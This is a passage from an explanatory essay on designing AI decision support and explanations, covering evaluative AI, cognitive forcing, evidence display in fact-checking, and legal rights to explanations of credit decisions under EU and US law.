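Buijsman therefore suggests giving AI systems other roles. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. He reports that either could refer a woman for further tests, and that the arrangement saved work and detected more cancers. The radiologist couldn't rely on the system too much or too little, because she didn't see its assessment. At a health insurer, software pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help. A sepsis system designed by Zhang and colleagues suggests conditions to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but doesn't indicate whether the patient has sepsis. The clinician can then justify the diagnosis with the test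 results alone.

These arrangements only limit the problem. A clinician could still come to depend on the sepsis system to choose tests, and Buijsman, in arguing for the system, assumes that clinicians can still choose them themselves.

### Evaluative AI

Miller wants to redesign the interaction more thoroughly. He blames the poor results of explainable AI on recommendations, which fix people's attention on one answer, and on explanations that only justify that answer. His alternative, evaluative AI, provides evidence for and against each option and doesn't necessarily recommend one.

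The design follows research on how experts decide. They tend to pick out a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives evidence for its own recommendation doesn't help people look for evidence against it.

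Miller illustrates the proposal with a skin lesion that might belong to any of seven categories. The software highlights three as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and usually less dangerous cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun damage). He admits that a real shortlist would probably look different. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other two in the same way before making the decision herself.

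To calculate such evidence, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence:

$$W=\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{finding, if this option is true})}{\Pr(\text{finding, if another option is true})}$$

The weight, W, is positive if the finding is more common when the option is true than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the three diagnoses are equally common and that two of Miller's findings occur as follows:

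| | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions that bleed | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Lesions that recently changed colour | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Weight of bleeding | −0.15 | +1.10 | −1.50 |
| Weight of colour change | +1.39 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

For basal cell carcinoma, the weight of bleeding is the natural logarithm of 60% divided by 20%, where 20% is the average for the other two diagnoses. A doctor who suspected this cancer because the lesion bleeds would see that bleeding does support it, but also that the colour change counts against it. For melanoma, she would see that the colour change counts strongly in favour and bleeding barely counts against. If she then found that the new colour was only dye from an antiseptic, she could disregard that row, and basal cell carcinoma would again be the best-supported diagnosis. Le and colleagues allow for an expert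 giving less weight to a finding she knows is irrelevant. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions, which uses named visual concepts as the findings.

One weakness is that anyone can recover the recommendation by adding up the weights, which in this example total about +1.2 for melanoma, +0.2 for basal cell carcinoma and −2.4 for actinic keratosis. If the evidence is misleading, withholding the conclusion won't protect her. A shortlist can mislead too. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses often accepted a wrong top choice.

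### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's answer with the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

| | Answer and evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence on all options |
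|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome (1 or 0), so it penalises confident mistakes. People scored significantly better with evidence on all options than with either alternative, and took no longer.

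Whether this would help in practice depends on how accurate the model is, because testing with a model that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with the usual recommendation, evidence on all options reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right answers by 6.6 points. If those reductions stayed the same with a better model, the losses would exceed the gains once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This threshold assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one. With three prices to choose from, some surely didn't, so the real threshold is lower.

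The evidence could also mislead. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Participants who saw the evidence on every option all chose "medium", but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz's experiment, which shared no author with the proposal, was less encouraging. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median, and paid them more for better estimates. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to click to see the evidence for and against.

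| Support | Brier score | Average time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 seconds |
| Model's probability only | 0.173 | 41.2 seconds |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56.4 seconds |
| Model's probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 seconds |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 51.7 seconds |

The differences in Brier scores were not significant, and with four estimates per participant they were bound to be noisy. But evaluative AI had the worst average, close to the 0.25 a person would get by always answering 50%. Only 62.6% of its users opened the evidence in every round. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

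Kornowicz's task may also have been a poor fit for the method. It had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and participants gained nothing by looking at the second option. Kornowicz generated the evidence by sorting SHAP values into positive and negative ones, which made it much like an ordinary feature attribution without the model's output. Le's task had three options, but a diagnosis may have dozens. Both experiments used members of the public, whereas Miller intends the method for experts who make infrequent, consequential decisions and have time to explore. His proposal remains plausible for such decisions, but unproven.

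### Making people think before they see the answer

A less radical approach keeps the recommendation but changes when people see it. Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for interventions that make people think as they make a decision. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of it with AI advice. Depending on the form, participants had to ask for the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then choose whether to revise it.

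Miller reports that these cognitive forcing measures slightly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, mainly because people rejected more incorrect recommendations. The measures did not significantly change overall performance. People liked the most effective designs least, which Buçinca and her co-authors attribute to reluctance to make mental effort. Le and colleagues add that cognitive forcing takes more time and reduces trust in the system.

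The dislike matters because hospitals and firms can't easily keep a tool that their staff resent. Evaluative AI may face the same problem, even though people like the idea of it. Miller described two advisers to an audience of more than 100. One announces an answer and defends it, while the other only comments on your own ideas. All but three people preferred the second. They might change their minds after using such an adviser many times a day, and Miller himself expects that people will like the extra work less.

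Experts who decide first may also be too slow to change their minds. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists made less use of AI advice if they had already formed an opinion, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference in overall score between clinicians who saw the AI opinion first and those who had to think first. But those who saw the AI opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Making people think first seems worthwhile when they are good enough to catch the system's errors, but it may mostly delay them or entrench their mistakes when the system is clearly better than they are.

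The content of the advice may matter as much as the timing. Buijsman cites an experiment in which de Jong and colleagues (2025) gave people partial explanations as a form of cognitive forcing. The explanations suited the task and made the output easier to check. Overreliance fell and performance improved.

### Showing people the evidence

A language model that checks facts can show its sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use sources alongside written explanations. The study gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict ("true" or "false") and its degree of certainty. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, a second received an explanation of the system's degree of certainty, and a third received no explanation. Everyone could open two documents that the system had used. The verdict was correct for half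 the claims, and participants decided whether to use it or do more research.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never produce as much energy as people had spent building it. The system judged this false with 31% certainty. The documents showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill might never produce that much energy, but a well-placed one could do so in three years or less. A reader can judge the claim from this without knowing anything about the system, and with little effort, because the document is already on the screen.

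| | Explanation of certainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Said they had used the documents | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People were far more likely to use a verdict when it was right, and explanations did not significantly change this. Averaged across all groups, they reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. Those given a written explanation opened fewer documents, apparently because they treated it as a summary, but some found the written explanation useful for spotting errors in the system's logic.

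Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the system's output successfully. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this because every group had the documents. People might have recognised some wrong verdicts from the system's low certainty or from their own knowledge. The researchers had also changed the task after early trials in which people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI system. Participants had five minutes per claim and were judging whether to rely on the system, so the results don't show how many claims they would have got right on their own.

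The placement of the evidence seems to have affected how often people opened it. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, 10–28% of people clicked on them. In this study, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. The explanations also referred to specific passages, which may have made checking easier. A fact-checking task probably also encourages more care than everyday questions do.

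Decision-makers need to check evidence too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to avoid bias and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A system that selected passages full of figures could therefore persuade people even when it was wrong, much as passages that seemed to support CORA's wrong answers led physicians to abandon correct ones.

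## What explanation is owed to the person a decision affects?

A loan officer who doubts an AI system's recommendation can reread the application, look for more evidence and overrule the system. The applicant can't run the model, and usually learns only that the lender has refused her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three things an explanation could do for her: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, or tell her what would have to change for her to get a different result.

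A fact that serves one of these aims may be useless for another. The applicant in the earlier credit example has a missed payment and a short employment record. If the missed payment is the bank's mistake, she needs to know that the lender counted it so she can have it corrected. If she did miss the payment, she can't undo it, and she would rather know whether a longer employment record would help. If she suspects that the lender treats young people unfairly, she would have to compare decisions about many people, because her own application can't show whether she is right.

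### A right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If the lender relies on a contract or the applicant's consent to make such a decision, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble, so Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation.

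In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they do have such a right. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. According to the Viennese court that later heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, but the company added nothing to it, and she had to sue again to enforce the ruling.

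The Viennese court consulted an expert, who thought the company should disclose its mathematical formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also thought the company should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used that formula.

The Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, since its main purpose is to let her respond to the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself. But a company can't refuse to explain a model because the model is complicated. The Court added that the Viennese court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.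 Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation, which is the remedy Wachter and colleagues proposed, although the ruling departs from their reading of the law.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

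### Decisions that people make with an AI system's help

These rights apply only to fully automated decisions. A lender can't avoid them by buying its scores from another company, because the Court ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other information, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

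Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. The article, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page notes that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

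It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used to assess credit, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay to 2 December 2027 applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right already applies.

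However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. An applicant refused in autumn 2026 therefore has a reasonable but uncertain claim to an explanation under the Act.

Article 86 may also require less than applicants expect. A lender could describe the role of the AI system ("the officer considered its score along with your bank statements") and the main elements of the decision without revealing how the model calculated the score.

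### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" could be enough.

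In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued a circular stating that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular interprets existing law, so lenders would still have to give reasons if the agency withdrew it.

A list of reasons helps the applicant find errors, because she can check the facts behind each one. But it is a poor guide to what she should change. If the lender names both the missed payment and the short employment record, she can't tell whether changing either one would be enough to reverse the decision.

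### The case for counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives her that information. Wachter and colleagues use the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The statement describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, not what happens inside the model. They doubt that anyone could usefully explain the internal workings of a large neural network to the public, because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

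Counterfactuals also disclose little about the algorithm and nothing about other customers, which reduces conflicts with trade secrecy and privacy. They can help the applicant find errors. If her income is really £50,000, she knows which figure to dispute. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to provide counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, and even when a person takes part in the decision.

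How much this helps her contest a refusal depends on how the case is reviewed. If an employee decides it afresh and ignores the algorithm, an explanation of the first decision has no practical effect on the second. The explanation is more useful if the employee considers the algorithm's assessment or reruns the algorithm with corrected data. Wachter and colleagues point out that after human review the new decision is no longer fully automated, so she may lose the GDPR's safeguards against it.

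Following a counterfactual as advice is riskier than using it to find errors, because the advice is only reliable if the person's other data stay the same, and often they don't. If an applicant who earns £30,000 moves to a job that pays £45,000, she will also have a short record with her new employer, and the lender might refuse the loan for that reason. Wachter and colleagues allow for counterfactuals that change several features together, such as income and career, but they don't try to model how one change causes another. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them.

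The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she applies again. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) tested how this might affect the advice, using a German credit dataset. They generated counterfactuals for a typical person with a model built from many decision trees, then tried them on a logistic regression. Fewer than half still worked. A lender could solve this by promising to honour its advice for a year, but none of the duties described above requires it to.

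### When the lender prefers not to be challenged

Bordt and colleagues object to all post-hoc explanations in disputes like this one. They distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the explanation to be as informative as possible, from adversarial ones, in which the parties' interests conflict. Developers looking for a fault are in a cooperative context, and a software company and the doctors who use its product mostly are too. A bank and a customer who may accuse it of discrimination are in an adversarial context. The bank has a reason to choose an explanation that the customer can't use against it.

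A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so the bank can choose an explanation without lying. According to Bordt and colleagues, the explanation depends on the choice of method, its settings, the model and the reference data. On the German credit records, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In an artificial example, changing the reference group from part of the population to all of it moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

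The lender in the credit example could do the same. Suppose it would rather not discuss employment records, because young people tend to have short ones and might complain of age discrimination. It could keep employment out of the applicant's Shapley values by choosing a baseline of people whose records are as short as hers. The resulting explanation would be as correct as any other, so she couldn't prove that the lender had chosen it to protect itself.

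American rules allow a similar choice. The commentary on Regulation B has long accepted more than one way to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. In the credit example, the people who only just pass have short employment records and no missed payments, so the first comparison would identify only the missed payment. The second would also identify her employment record if some applicants have long ones.

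Counterfactuals give the lender less choice in this case, because removing the missed payment is the only single change that reverses the refusal. But if the lender accepted risks of up to 35% instead of 25%, a longer employment record would also be enough, and the lender could tell her about whichever change it preferred.

A lender's interests conflict only partly with a refused applicant's, since the lender also wants customers who will repay and may be glad to tell her how to become one. The objection is therefore stronger when she wants to contest a decision than when she wants advice. In the Austrian case, for example, the company had little to gain from helping the woman challenge her score, and what it told her seemed to contradict the result.

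### Fixing the explanation in advance

One remedy would be for regulators to decide which explanation lenders must give. For example, they could require lenders to list every change to a single feature that would reverse the refusal, instead of choosing one. This would work if applicants could count on there being a few such changes. But Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on breast cancer data, and found many such changes for the linear model and none for the random forest, though both had similarly low error. A lender could avoid giving useful answers by choosing a model like the random forest.

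Günther and colleagues doubt that current local methods could satisfy Article 86 without the extra guarantees described earlier. A guarantee that the explanation holds for a range of similar cases would be especially useful to an applicant who plans to reapply, because their circumstances will rarely match the counterfactual exactly.

### Letting someone else test the model

An outside examiner would at least need to run the model to check the lender's explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly. Suppose an examiner runs a lender's model on 1,000 people under 25 and 1,000 older people who are equally likely to repay, and it approves 400 of the younger group and 700 of the older group. Each young person refused might have been told, truthfully, that their employment record was short, but none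 of those explanations would have revealed the difference in approval rates.

This is a strong argument for giving regulators access to models, and EU data protection authorities already have the power to demand the information they need for their work. But the applicant still needs an explanation. An examiner who finds the model fair overall may never notice that the lender mistakenly recorded one customer's payment as missed. That customer needs to see the data the lender used, and a counterfactual can show her which errors would have changed the result.

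Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the lender this much discretion should require interpretable models instead of black boxes. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this when the parties have opposed interests. With a short points table like the one in the last section, the applicant could work out the effect of any correction or change herself, and the lender couldn't hide a factor by choosing a different baseline. The table would probably also satisfy the Court's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation. But the lender could still choose among many equally accurate tables, including one that gives no points for employment and one that gives several, so an examiner would have to ask why the lender chose the table it uses.
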